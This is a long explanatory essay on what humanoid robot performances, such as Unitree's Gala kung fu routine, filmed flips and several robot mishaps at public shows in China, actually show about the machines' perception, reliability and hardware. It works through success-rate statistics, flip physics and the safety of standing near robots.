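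The same Gala included a stronger claim of autonomy, which drew less attention abroad. In a short film shown during the programme, a robot from Galbot rolled walnuts in its hand, folded clothes and picked up broken glass. Galbot's founder, Wang He, told Global Times that the robot decided on these actions at the time, unlike the robots that danced and did martial arts. He said that glass breaks differently every time and that a garment never lies the same way twice. If he is right, software chose the movements according to what the robot sensed, which is much closer to what a job requires. The evidence is weaker than for the kung fu because the demonstration was filmed rather than performed live, and a film crew can repeat a shot until it works. Goldman Sachs, as 陈 and colleagues report, concluded that the Gala had displayed progress in hardware and whole-body control, but that real AI ability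 still needed verification.

### Weapons, tables and walls

The Unitree engineer said the staff, nunchaku and sword were difficult because the robot had to sense the state of the weapon and any outside disturbance in real time. Nunchaku are the hardest of the three because they are two sticks joined by a short chain or cord, and the free stick swings on its own. The team built a physical model of each weapon and trained the robots with it in simulation until the controller could sense how the weapon was moving and set the torques to match.

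This doesn't require a camera. A person can feel a bag swinging with their eyes closed because the load on their arm changes. A robot can in principle do the same with its joints. If the wrist lags behind its target more than usual, the stick is probably pulling against it. The engineer didn't specify which sensors the robots used. If they used only joint sensors, they were sensing an object outside their bodies entirely through proprioception. That works for an object already in the hand whose weight and length the engineers measured beforehand. It wouldn't help a robot find a staff on the floor or tell a staff from a broom.

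Viewers were also puzzled by how the robots gripped the weapons. Xiong's source suspected at first that the smaller robots had only closed fists, but changed his mind after Unitree released a training video showing fingers. Geopolitechs reports that the robots both spun and caught sticks. Catching is the more interesting skill, because a robot would have to either see the stick in flight or rely on the thrower to send it to the same place every time. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened.

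A robot may be able to vault a table or flip off a wall without seeing it. The stage crew decides where the table stands, and the engineers can put a table of exactly that height into the simulation, so the vault becomes part of the reference motion. The robot then needs to reach the right spot at the right speed, and Unitree's positioning system, if it works as described, could guide it there without detecting the table. Xiong's source found it remarkable that the robots could reach backwards to a support they weren't facing, and suggested rear cameras or shared vision. A simpler explanation is that the table's position was given to the robots in advance.

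Viewers could not tell from the broadcast whether the robot saw the table or was only following rehearsed positions. Moving the table 30 centimetres after the last rehearsal, without changing the software, would have tested this, because a robot that was only following rehearsed positions would have jumped where the table used to be.

### When the scene changed

Nobody moved the table at the Gala, but at several smaller events in 2026 people or objects got in a performing robot's way, and videos of the incidents spread widely. The videos are useful evidence, although most come with press reports and no technical account.

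On 21 March, a robot twirling and kicking inside a cordoned area at a public show in Shaanxi province, north-west China, hit a boy in the face with its outstretched arm. Handlers rushed in to pull it away, and the robot carried on with its routine, according to NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026). Infobae's *Robot humanoide se sale de control y golpea a un niño* (2026) identifies the robot as a G1 and adds that it turned unexpectedly towards the front row and also brushed a second child's face.

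The most telling detail is that the routine continued. A program that reacted to people within arm's reach would have stopped or pulled the arm in, so whatever this robot sensed, it had no effective response to a child standing there. The video doesn't show why. The robot may have had no sensor covering that area, or the dance program may have ignored the sensor's readings. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), another machine-written summary, states that the robot failed to detect the child. That wording suggests the robot was set up to detect people, but there is no evidence that it was.

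It is also unclear why the robot was close enough to hit anyone. It might have drifted, as Shehata's did, or somebody might have started it in the wrong place or steered it there. The manufacturer had not commented a week later, according to Gazeta.ru's *Танцующиий робот ударил ребенка на выставке в Китае* (2026).

In May, a humanoid dancing to Michael Jackson's "Billie Jean" on a small stage at a robot shop in Shenzhen stumbled over a step, regained its balance, performed a few more moves and then fell at the same spot. An assistant dragged it off, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot dancing to Michael Jackson's Billie Jean falls mid-performance in China*. The step was behind the robot, which did a moonwalk between the two stumbles, according to a Croatian report, Bug's *Robot pokušao "moonwalk" po stepenicama pa završio na podu*.

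This short clip shows the difference between balance and perception more clearly than the Gala does. The recovery from the first stumble is good evidence of closed-loop balance. The robot's return to the same step suggests that it had neither seen the step nor changed its route after hitting it. Dancing backwards is what we would expect from a prepared routine on a stage that was too short for it. But an operator may have misjudged the distance, and the published reports don't establish whether the robot had sensors that could have detected the step. One recovery and one fall are also too few to estimate how often the robot would recover from a stumble.

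A robot was dancing and kicking on a school sports field in Xinjiang, China, when pupils ran on to join it. It tripped and fell. NDTV's *Dancing Humanoid Robot Loses Control During Sports Day Event In China* reports that it then kicked at the pupils, who backed away, until its handler ran on and picked it up. Nobody was hurt. Many reports attributed the failure to the crowd, which had supposedly confused the robot, but that explanation seems to come from a bystander. Soha's *Robot 'nổi loạn' tại ngày hội thể thao trường học*, a Vietnamese report, quotes a local resident as saying that too many people had upset the robot and that it only wanted to dance.

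*নাচতে গিয়ে নিয়ন্ত্রণ হারিয়ে কুংফু শুরু করে রোবট*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, says the pupils' arrival was planned, so the organisers had prepared them for the robot. It also says the robot got up facing the wrong way before it fell again and kicked towards the pupils. This may explain the apparent attack. If the Xinjiang robot's training scored posture relative to the robot's own heading, as Shehata's did, the robot would have carried on with the kicks in its routine after getting up, aimed at whoever was now in front of it. No report confirms this.

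The robot may have fallen because a playing field is softer and less even than a stage; every version of Shehata's dance failed on soft foam. The crowd could also have contributed if the robot was using lidar to find its position, though nobody has reported whether it was. Lidar positioning compares measured distances with the surroundings the robot expects, and dozens of running pupils would block its view of those surroundings. The incident shows that the robot, or whoever was controlling it, didn't adjust safely to people nearby, but it doesn't show that the robot noticed them.

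Two other cases are easy to confuse with these. On 1 June a robot, probably a G1, kicked a boy in the stomach while performing near children without clear barriers at a tourist site in Xinjiang. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) records that nobody established the cause. In August a Unitree robot doing a martial-arts show at a museum in Hubei kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). The family settled with the museum's operator. Both cases strengthen the argument for keeping spectators well back, but they add little evidence about what the robots could sense.

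In April, a humanoid dancing at a university sports event in Xi'an unexpectedly grabbed a student in a hug. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes the malfunction to interference from drone signals. If that is correct, the robot was acting on radio signals while it danced, which could have come from a person with a controller or from a system synchronising several robots. A spectator who thought the robot was dancing entirely by itself would then have been wrong. However, the OECD summary is machine-written, and organisers may find it convenient to blame interference.

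### What makers could disclose

Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska, robotics specialists at Edinburgh Napier University, recommend telling the public how far a robot is under direct or remote control, according to Soha. They propose this as a safety measure, since people judge how close to stand partly by what they think the robot can notice. It would help viewers of videos just as much. A maker could answer all four questions in a caption if it disclosed the following:

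- which movements people fixed before the performance, and which the software selected during it;
- what helped the robot to stay up, including ropes, mats, launching platforms, special shoes and people standing by;
- which sensors affected the movements, and what each was for, such as finding the robot's place on the stage or avoiding a person;
- who could send commands during the performance, what the commands could do, and which of them that person sent.

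Answers to the last two need to be specific. A company should explain how the robot used its sensors during the performance, because many robots have lidar and cameras but don't use them to dance. A parent in the front row needs to know, for example, if the robot used lidar only to stay in formation and would not have stopped for a person. The company should also distinguish a joystick from an emergency stop, which every robot used in public ought to have. For a group act, it could publish the log of messages between the robots and the control desk, because a synchronised group needs a radio link and viewers can't see the messages sent over it.

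Claims about perception also need testing, preferably with an outsider choosing what to change. The outsider could move the table, put a box on the route or send a padded dummy across the stage, and the company could publish the number of attempts and what the robot did in each. Unitree could run such a test on the Gala routine without revealing its software.

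## One good performance and a reliable skill

A video of a robot landing a flip proves that the robot can do it, but without the number of attempts, viewers can't tell whether it succeeds every time or once in twenty tries. An employer could use a robot that succeeds every time, but not one that usually fails.

### What a good clip proves

Suppose a robot succeeds at a move with probability p on each attempt, and a crew films N attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of getting at least one good take is

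1 − (1 − p)^N

If a move works one time in five, a film crew has about an 89 per cent chance of getting a good clip within ten takes (1 − 0.8^10).

| How often the move really works | Chance of a good clip in 1 take | In 10 takes | In 50 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

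A crew that films ten takes will almost certainly get a good clip whether the robot's move works half the time or 99 times in 100, so someone who sees only the clip can't tell how reliable the move is. The clip is evidence against a very low success rate, but its strength depends on the number of takes, which viewers rarely know.

A long uncut take is better evidence of reliability. If a routine has ten moves and each works nine times in ten, the whole routine works only about 35 per cent of the time, assuming the moves fail independently. An editor who can cut between moves needs each move to work only once. But even without cuts, ten takes give about a 99 per cent chance of at least one complete success.

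Damage limits how many takes a crew can film. A robot that lands badly may break, so a company with two prototypes can't film fifty failed backflips. A clean clip of a violent move therefore suggests that the failures were either fairly rare or fairly gentle.

Companies seldom publish a success rate or number of takes with their videos. Unitree came closer than most in 2025 with a video of its G1 doing a side flip from a standing start. In the caption, which the engineering website Wevolver reposted, Unitree claimed "Zero malfunctions/damage occurred during programming and filming." If that is true, the robot was sturdy enough to get through both undamaged. But Unitree didn't say how many flips the robot attempted, and a robot can fall on a mat without damage.

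### What an unbroken run proves

When a robot succeeds every time in a known number of attempts, we can calculate how unreliable it could still be. A robot with success rate p has a chance of p^n of succeeding n times in a row. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 0.05^(1/n)

This is a 95 per cent lower bound. If the true rate were below it, a run that long would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate is probably higher than the bound.

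| Successes in a row, with no failures | Success rate the run supports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 24 | 88% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Shehata's fifth Awa Odori version succeeded in all three trials, but three successes only support a success rate of at least about 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For a long run of n trials without a failure, this lower bound is approximately 1 − 3/n.

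The calculation also assumes that someone decided in advance which attempts to count. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 79 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row at some point in twenty attempts. If a team keeps trying until it gets three in a row and reports only those three, the result is much weaker evidence of reliability than the table suggests.

A group performance can give more evidence of reliability than a solo one, because many robots attempt the routine at once. None of Unitree's robots fell at the 2026 Gala. If there were 24 of them, that result supports a success rate of at least about 88 per cent for each robot. But published counts range from "more than a dozen" to "more than twenty", and with only twelve robots the figure would be 78 per cent.

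Both figures assume that the robots' failures are independent, so one robot's fall makes another's no more likely. That is doubtful, because the robots shared a floor, a synchronising system and probably most of their software. A corrupted file like the one that made Shehata's robot tremble and fall could have brought down every robot that loaded it. If one robot's fall always meant that all of them fell, the 24 robots would count as a single trial, and the bound would drop to 5 per cent. The true bound is somewhere in between, and nobody outside the company has the data to say where. The Gala also took place on one evening and one stage, so it couldn't show how the robots would cope with a different floor.

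### What research teams publish

Researchers sometimes publish the missing numbers. Wang and colleagues, whose OmniXtreme system controls many motions with one network, tried 24 motions on a real G1. They counted a trial as successful if the robot finished without anyone intervening or a safety system stopping it. The table gives their results by type of skill, and the last column adds the 95 per cent lower bound calculated from their counts.

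| Skill | Motions | Successful trials | Success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 53 of 55 | 96% | 89% |
| Handsprings | 5 | 31 of 35 | 89% | 76% |
| Acrobatics | 4 | 12 of 15 | 80% | 56% |
| Breakdance | 5 | 19 of 22 | 86% | 68% |
| Martial arts | 3 | 28 of 30 | 93% | 80% |
| All | 24 | 143 of 157 | 91% | 86% |

These rates are impressive for such violent movements, and the flips had the highest. But the robot attempted each motion only six or seven times on average, and the published rates cover groups of motions. If both failed flips came from the same motion, that motion may have worked only about three times in four. The 24 tested motions come from a library of about 60, and the results don't cover the rest.

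The definition of success matters too, since a robot that stumbled on landing but stayed up would pass. Some failures had little to do with balance. When the team left out a training penalty for braking the motors too hard, the robot's electrical protection tended to cut in during acrobatic landings. Wang and colleagues reported this comparison between training methods only with symbols for stable, inconsistent and failed execution, and gave no trial counts. When the Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced the system, it summarised the results as "high success rates".

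Another difficulty is that research teams test their robots on different motions and define success differently. *Switch-JustDance* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposed a cheap common test, the video game *Just Dance* on the Nintendo Switch. A player copies a dancer on the screen while holding a motion-sensing controller, and the game gives a score of up to 13,333. The researchers strapped the controller to a G1's hand and tested three tracking policies, which other groups had trained without using the game. Each policy followed the on-screen dancer's movements, retargeted from the video.

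Each policy attempted five dances three times, for 15 trials with each of two versions of the movements, one smoothed and one sharper and prepared beforehand. A trial succeeded if the robot completed the whole dance, which lasted more than three minutes, without falling or overheating. Success rates ranged from 33 per cent (5 of 15 trials) to 80 per cent (12 of 15).

Even these figures overstate the robots' ability, because each robot was attached to a safety gantry, an overhead frame that sometimes stopped it from falling. In simulation, one policy never finished a dance with the sharper movements, but it finished 80 per cent of those dances on the real robot. Kim and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the gantry. Only one of the three policies could complete a whole dance without it.

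The robots also scored well below people, with the best policy averaging 2,900 points against 8,538 for ten human volunteers. In one setting, a robot matched the dancer's posture more closely than the volunteers did, with an average joint error of 89 millimetres against 112. It still scored less than a third as much, probably because the game also rewards rhythm and acceleration. The score depends mainly on the movement of one hand, so a player could do well while barely moving their legs. Processing delays probably hurt the robots' timing in the smoothed setting, although the robots scored no better when the researchers prepared the movements in advance and lined them up with the game by hand.

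### The fall of the H2-X

Within two days in October 2026, Unitree released a polished video of a new humanoid and attempted a live demonstration. The video, released on 21 October, shows the H2-X "Kung Fu Legend Guardian" delivering flying kicks, rolling over a car, and denting a car door and bonnet with its feet and elbows. The robot also jumps from a platform about 4 metres high, rolls forward to soften the landing and stands up, according to Guancha's *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026). In other scenes it blocks a knife attack, pushes a pedestrian out of the way of a car and lifts the front of a vehicle to free someone underneath. Unitree intends the robot for security and emergency rescue, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

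凤凰网科技's *宇树发布H2-X“功夫传奇”机器人，这次主打“守护”* (2026) pointed out that the scenes don't establish that the robot could carry out such rescues by itself in real surroundings. ETV Bharat's *Unitree's New 'Kung Fu Robot' Wants To Protect Users From Danger* (2026) noted that Unitree hadn't made clear whether the robot acted on its own or followed a planned routine. The company claimed a maximum endurance of about eight hours, but ETV Bharat reports that this applies to a standing robot. Press accounts of the launch mention no success rate for the jump or the kicks.

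The next day, a white H2-X performed at a conference in Hangzhou that Unitree's partners attended. It tried a side flip on a padded mat, failed to steady itself on landing and fell heavily on its side. Its right lower leg came off at the joint. TechWeb's *宇树H2-X人形机器人侧空翻表演时腿部脱落，官方暂未回应* (2026) gives this account and adds that some reports described sparks at the knee. Guancha gives the same order of events.

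HK01's *宇樹科技機械人大型奔現翻車* (2026) gives a different account. In its detailed description, there was a loud crack as the robot took off and spun, the lower leg flew to the edge of the stage, and only then did the robot collapse. That order would mean the structure failed and probably no controller could have saved the landing, whereas if the robot fell first, its balance failed and its leg was too weak to survive the fall. HK01's opening paragraph describes the leg breaking on landing, so the robot more likely fell first, though this is not certain.

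TechWeb lists several causes that commentators have suggested. Landing forces of several thousand newtons may have overloaded a pin in the joint, especially if the sensor readings arrived a few milliseconds late. The leg may have been made of light materials with little strength to spare. A motor strong enough to kick in a car door may not be good at absorbing a landing. None of these explanations has been confirmed. Unitree hadn't commented publicly by 25 October and didn't reply when Global Times contacted it that day.

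On the day of the fall, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told the same conference that a robot can't necessarily carry out an AI model's commands accurately in the real world. Guancha reports that he was thinking especially of contact with objects, where both sensors and motors can be slightly off.

The fall is weak evidence about the robot's reliability. A single failure rules out only success rates above 95 per cent, just as a single success rules out only those below 5 per cent. If the H2-X landed this flip 99 times in 100, it was very unlucky to fall in front of an audience, but if it landed the flip four times in five, the fall was no great surprise. The video and the fall don't settle which rate is closer to the truth, since the company chose the takes in the video and the failed attempt became news because the robot fell.

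Collections of failures have the same problem. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), another machine-written summary, reports that humanoids lost control, crashed into barriers and in at least one case broke at the waist during preparations for two robot events in Beijing in August 2026. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* lists the H2-X fall with earlier accidents in Shenzhen, Xinjiang and Shaanxi. These cases show that failures happen in several places and ways, but they can't give a failure rate because nobody has counted the performances that went smoothly.

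### How much better a live show is

Live, unedited shows avoid the problem of chosen takes, which makes them much better evidence of reliability. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be one that lands a move 95 per cent of the time or one that lands it 20 per cent of the time. The reliable robot is almost certain to produce at least one good clip from ten takes, and the unreliable robot has an 89 per cent chance of doing so. Seeing a good clip chosen from ten takes therefore raises our confidence that the robot is the reliable one from 50 to about 53 per cent. One success in a single live attempt raises it to about 83 per cent.

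A live group show is also evidence of how reliable the makers believe their robots are. If each of 24 robots had a 95 per cent chance of completing the routine, and their failures were independent, at least one would fail in 71 per cent of shows. For a 90 per cent chance that none fails, each robot would need a success rate of about 99.6 per cent. A company that puts two dozen robots on national television has probably seen them do well in rehearsal. Rehearsal records would still be stronger evidence than the company's confidence, and the H2-X shows that a company can misjudge a risk or accept one.

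But even in a live show, where a team can't pick its best take, it can still pick the moves. It can rehearse thirty, drop the ten that fail most often and perform the rest. The audience then sees a fair test of only the remaining moves, on the floor where the team practised them. In October 2026, 110 humanoids set a Guinness record for synchronised dancing, according to Global Times. If all of them had finished independently without falling, that would support a success rate of at least about 97 per cent, but only for that dance in that place.

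### The standard of work

A worker repeats a task far more often than a performer repeats a routine. A robot doing a one-minute task throughout an eight-hour shift repeats it 480 times. At a success rate of 99 per cent, it fails about five times per shift and completes fewer than one shift in a hundred without a failure. At 91 per cent, the overall rate in Wang and colleagues' trials, it would fail about 43 times per shift.

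The success rate an employer needs depends on what happens after a failure. If the robot notices that it has dropped a towel and picks it up again, it loses a few seconds. If a person has to spend five minutes fixing each failure, one robot would take up more than three and a half hours of that person's day at a 91 per cent success rate, and about 24 minutes at 99 per cent. Limiting failures to one per shift requires a success rate of about 99.8 per cent. Some failures, such as falling on a colleague or losing a leg, are unacceptable even if they happen much less often.

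High success rates are also easier to prove when a robot does routine work. Supporting a success rate of 99.8 per cent takes about 1,440 successes in a row. A robot doing one-minute tasks could reach that number in three eight-hour shifts, while a robot performing one show a night would need almost four years.

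## What acrobatics show about the machine itself

A single landed backflip is good evidence about a robot's hardware but little evidence of its reliability. The flip takes about a second and requires strong, fast joints, a battery that can deliver a burst of power, a frame that survives the landing, and sensors and a computer that can keep up with the motion. A weakness in any of these usually ruins the flip.

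### The physics of a flip

A robot in the air has nothing to push against, so the take-off determines how high it rises, how long it stays up and how much spin it carries. If the centre of mass rises by a height h after the feet leave the floor, the take-off speed is √(2gh) and the energy needed for that rise is mgh, where m is the robot's mass and g is 9.8 m/s². Unitree lists the G1's weight as about 35 kilograms but doesn't publish a flip height, so the table uses three assumed heights.

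| Assumed rise of the centre of mass | Take-off speed | Energy | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 2.4 m/s | 103 joules | 0.49 s |
| 0.5 m | 3.1 m/s | 172 joules | 0.64 s |
| 0.7 m | 3.7 m/s | 240 joules | 0.76 s |

A robot that rises half a metre has to spin at about 10 radians per second, or one and a half turns a second, to complete a somersault. It can spin faster by tucking in its limbs, as a diver does.

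The G1's battery holds roughly 0.42 kilowatt-hours, and 172 joules is only about a hundredth of one per cent of that. The difficulty is delivering the energy quickly. If the legs push the body up through 0.25 metres before take-off, the push lasts 0.16 seconds and the feet press on the floor with about 1,030 newtons, three times the robot's weight. During the push, the legs supply an average of about 1.6 kilowatts. By comparison, a battery that lasts two hours in ordinary use supplies an average of only about 0.2 kilowatts.

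Each leg carries half of that force, about 515 newtons. When the knee is bent at a right angle, a line from hip to foot passes about 0.21 metres from the knee, so the knee motor needs a torque of about 515 × 0.21, or 108 newton-metres. Unitree lists a maximum of 90 newton-metres for the strongest joint in the standard G1 and 120 in the EDU version, which it sells for research and teaching. The robot can reduce the load on its knees by leaning and using its hips and ankles, but even a half-metre jump takes the knees close to their limit.

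Landing is even harder on the robot. If the legs fold by 0.15 metres to stop the fall, the average force is about 1,490 newtons, more than four times the robot's weight, and the landing takes a tenth of a second. A soft mat reduces the force.

The controller has little time to react. In the OmniXtreme experiments on the G1, Wang and colleagues measured that computing each command took about 10 of the 20 milliseconds available. In 20 milliseconds, a robot falling at 3.1 metres per second drops 6 centimetres, and one spinning at 10 radians per second turns through 11 degrees. A landing that lasts a tenth of a second allows only five commands, so the robot has to prepare its legs before it touches the floor.

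In August 2026 Unitree released a video of a robot nicknamed "Superman" that it says can jump 2 metres from a standing start. That is about 30 centimetres above the human record, according to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026). People reach such heights only when the jump is measured to the feet and they tuck up their legs, so the robot's body probably rose by less than 2 metres. Raising its body the full 2 metres would need a take-off speed of 6.3 metres per second and four times as much energy per kilogram as the half-metre jump. The figures come from Unitree's own demonstration and have not been independently verified, according to Free Press Journal's *China's 'Superman' Robot Claims To Outrun Usain Bolt*.

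### Why simulated flips fail on real motors

Training programs often give each simulated motor a single maximum torque, whatever its speed. Real electric motors can produce less torque at high speeds, because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's and leaves less to drive current through the coils. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each simulated motor a limit that depends on speed. The G1's knee motor can drive the leg with up to 111 newton-metres of torque at speeds up to 14.5 radians per second. Above that speed, the limit falls linearly to zero at 22.7 radians per second.

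At 18 radians per second, for example, the knee can supply only 64 newton-metres. It reaches that speed when the leg is straightening at 2.7 metres per second and the knee is still 60 degrees short of straight, which is plausible late in a jump. A network trained without this limit on torque at high speed can learn to finish its push with more torque than the real motor can supply. The real robot would then take off too slowly or with too little spin.

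Landing causes a different problem. As the knee folds, the leg turns the motor against its own torque, so the motor acts as a generator and sends electricity back towards the battery. Power is torque times speed, so a knee that resists with 100 newton-metres while folding at 10 radians per second absorbs 1,000 watts. A surge like that can trip the robot's electrical protection, which stops the motor while the robot still needs it to control the landing.

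Wang and colleagues discouraged such landings by subtracting a penalty from the training score whenever a knee absorbed more than 150 watts:

penalty = 10 × ((braking power − 150) / 500)²

At 1,000 watts the penalty is about 29, while the reward for perfectly tracking the reference motion is only 5. Training therefore strongly favors a softer landing, even if it departs from the reference.

Flips became stable on the real robot once the simulation included the motors' speed limits. Breakdancing also needed harsher random disturbances in training, and acrobatic landings needed the braking penalty as well. Most of the remaining failures happened during hard landings, when the current or power exceeded its limit or the battery's voltage dropped too low. The same motions worked in simulation, and the team concluded that neither poor tracking nor lost balance caused the failures.

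A successful flip is fairly direct evidence that a robot's motors, battery and electronics can deliver and absorb short bursts of power, and it is better evidence than the manufacturer's published figures. In *PROOF* (2026), a study of parkour by the four-legged Unitree Go2, aggressive moves transferred badly from simulation to the real robot when researchers simulated it with its published peak torque of 45 newton-metres. The moves transferred much better when the researchers lowered the simulated limit to 30.

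### What a flip leaves untested

The table gives the current figures from Unitree's pages for the G1 and the H2, the two models in the 2026 Gala routine. The G1's listed height is slightly above the 1.27 metres Zhao reported.

| | G1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.32 m | 1.82 m |
| Weight | About 35 kg | About 70 kg |
| Strongest leg joint | 90 N·m (EDU: 120) | 360 N·m |
| Arm load | About 2 kg (EDU: 3) | About 7 kg rated, 15 kg peak |
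| Hands | None; optional on EDU | None; optional on EDU |
| Battery life | About 2 hours | About 3 hours |
| Warranty | 8 months (EDU: 18) | 8 months (EDU: 12) |

The torque figures are maximums. A motor's heat grows roughly with the square of its torque, so it can hold its maximum only briefly. *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid arm from the Korean university KAIST whose upper-arm motors can produce 180 newton-metres for 26 seconds but only 56 for half an hour. The higher torque is about three times the lower and generates about ten times the heat. A flip needs high torque for only a fraction of a second, which is too short for heat to matter much.

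Heat is a major constraint on longer efforts. Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, entered a G1 in running races in Beijing in August 2026. Before they modified the robot, its heat protection stopped the motors after about 50 metres of running, and the robot fell. They added metal plates to carry heat away, trained the robot to use less torque at the hips and wrote a program to slow it down when it got too hot. Even so, during a 1,500-metre race that lasted under eight minutes, the hottest motor electronics went from 53 to 119 °C, one degree below the temperature at which the program would have slowed the robot.

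Running is harder on the motors than most jobs, so this doesn't show that a G1 would overheat while stacking shelves. But a motor also heats up when it holds a box in place, because producing torque takes current even when nothing moves. Better control can reduce the heating. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), a four-legged robot carrying 3 kilograms had to stop after 7 minutes because one knee motor overheated. With a controller trained to limit motor temperatures, it walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out.

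Flips are also poor evidence of how much a robot can carry, because they rely mainly on the legs. In Wang and colleagues' motor model, the G1's shoulder and elbow motors can produce about 25 newton-metres of driving torque, less than a quarter of the knee's. A handspring loads the arms heavily, but only for a moment and with the elbows fairly straight, whereas holding a weight out in front takes sustained torque at the shoulder. The H2's arm is 0.69 metres long, so holding 15 kilograms at full reach would take 101 newton-metres at the shoulder, plus the torque to hold up the arm itself. The strongest arm joint supplies at most 120. The rated 7 kilograms would take 47, which leaves much more in reserve. Unitree notes that the load the G1's arm can carry also varies greatly with how far the arm extends.

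A backflip does not test a robot's grip or touch sensors, because a robot can do one without hands. The standard G1 has no hands, but Unitree offers a three-fingered hand for the EDU version, with touch sensors as a further option.

Battery life is easier to manage. A G1 would need about four charges for an eight-hour shift, and a worker can swap its battery quickly. Recharging a battery takes at least 1.8 hours at the charger's listed current, so two batteries and one charger could almost keep a robot running, though someone or something has to swap them.

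A few minutes of acrobatics can't show how a robot's gears will wear over thousands of hours of work. When the KAIST team ran in the gears of their arm under load, friction fell but backlash, the free play between the gear teeth, increased. Half a degree of play at the shoulder would let the hand of a 0.69-metre arm move by 6 millimetres. An error of that size could go unnoticed in a dance, but not when a robot is fitting a plug into a socket.

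### When a full-size robot falls

The power that lets a humanoid do a flip also makes it dangerous to stand beside. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. Brooks has built humanoids since the 1990s, but his present company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he also has a commercial interest in the question.

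Brooks argues that today's humanoids stay upright by using their motors to put a lot of energy into the body whenever it becomes unstable. If the robot recovers, its legs remove that energy by pushing against the floor, but if it falls, the legs keep the energy and can swing fast into someone nearby. Brooks told a commenter that cutting power to the motors during a fall wouldn't solve this because the limbs would already be moving.

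Size makes this worse. Doubling every length of a robot multiplies its volume, and so its mass, by 2³ = 8, and Brooks concludes that a robot twice as big needs eight times as much energy to move in the same way. A small humanoid that seems safe to stand beside is therefore little evidence that a large one is safe. If anything, a factor of eight is too low for a simple topple, because the bigger robot also falls twice as far.

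Real robots don't follow this scaling exactly. The H2 is 38 per cent taller than the G1 and weighs twice as much. If each robot's centre of mass is at half its height, a toppling G1 releases about 230 joules and a toppling H2 about 620, nearly three times as much, not counting any energy the motors add. An adult the size of the H2 would release as much energy in a fall, but people are softer and usually try to avoid landing on others.

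A reply under Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, acknowledges much of the problem. It says safety standards for industrial robots need to expand to cover humanoids, and that for now makers can keep humanoids in workcells, areas physically separated from people, as factories do with other robots. It calls 24 months a conservative estimate for an industrial robot that is safe enough to leave the workcell. Brooks answered that all future timelines "are conservative until they are not". Unitree asks users of the G1 and the H2 to keep a "sufficient safe distance" from the robot but doesn't say how far that is.

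### Health checks and falling prices

Some people in the industry describe the performances as tests of the machine. Yao Qiyuan, co-founder of the Shenzhen robot maker EngineAI, compared dancing to a health check in China Daily's *Robots take center stage* (2026). He said that being able to dance every day shows a person is in good shape, and that the same is true of robots. The technology analyst Ma Jihua likened athletic feats to "stress tests" in Asianet Newsable's *China's 'Superhuman' Robot Reaches 12.66 metres Per Second, Beats Usain Bolt's Record*, but cautioned that a record doesn't mean all the practical challenges are solved.

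I'd put more weight on the "every day" in Yao's comparison than on the dancing.

Performing daily for months shows that a robot has some durability, which a single performance can't show. Rental firms may have the best evidence of this. Lei Yonglin, who rents out six humanoids and six robot dogs in Changsha, told China Daily that his robots are heavily booked, at 3,000 to 5,000 yuan ($430 to $720) a show. His repair records would reveal more about the hardware than any video. Yao doesn't present dance as preparation for factory work. He said that factory robots needn't look human and that a single arm is sometimes enough, while the human form brings "emotional value".

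These machines are also getting cheaper. Unitree has cut the advertised starting price of the G1 from $16,000 to $13,500, or about 16 per cent. RobotShop's *Unitree H2 Overview* gave a starting price of $30,000 for the H2, citing Unitree's website, but Unitree now asks buyers to contact its sales team. Lower prices suggest that companies can make strong, light motors and joints more cheaply, although a company can also cut prices to win customers. More laboratories can now afford capable hardware, and their experiments may in time make the robots more useful.

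But Shehata, Inami's team and Wang's team all used versions of the G1 with 29 joints. The cheapest G1 has 23 joints and no hands, and Unitree doesn't offer buyers the option of developing their own software for it. Unitree gives the price of the EDU version only on request.

A low-priced robot can still be expensive per hour of work. If a $13,500 robot lasted only as long as its eight-month warranty and worked 40 hours a week, the machine alone would cost nearly $10 per hour. It may well last longer, which would lower that figure, but hands and spare batteries would raise it.

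## Why a backflip can be easier for a robot than picking up a can

A robot that lands a flip has strong legs and fast electronics. Many viewers conclude that it must also be able to do simple jobs. Spelled out, their reasoning goes something like this:

1. Robots can do moves, such as backflips, that few people can do.
2. Whoever can do a harder thing can also do an easier one.
3. Most manual work is easier than a backflip.

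Therefore robots can do most manual work, or soon will.

### Harder for whom?

Robots do perform backflips, and most manual work is easier than a backflip for people, but it doesn't follow that robots can do manual work, because how hard a task is depends on who is doing it. A robot that can do something hard for robots can plausibly also do what is easy for robots, but whether manual work is easy for robots is what the viewer was trying to find out. We have no reason to expect a machine that can do something hard for people to also be able to do what people find easier.

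People who can do something hard can usually do easier things, but not always, and plenty of gymnasts can't cook. We assume a gymnast can pick up a can because nearly every adult can, including the great majority who can't do a backflip. We have no such background knowledge about robots. A Unitree G1 without hands can do a flip, but it can't grip a can.

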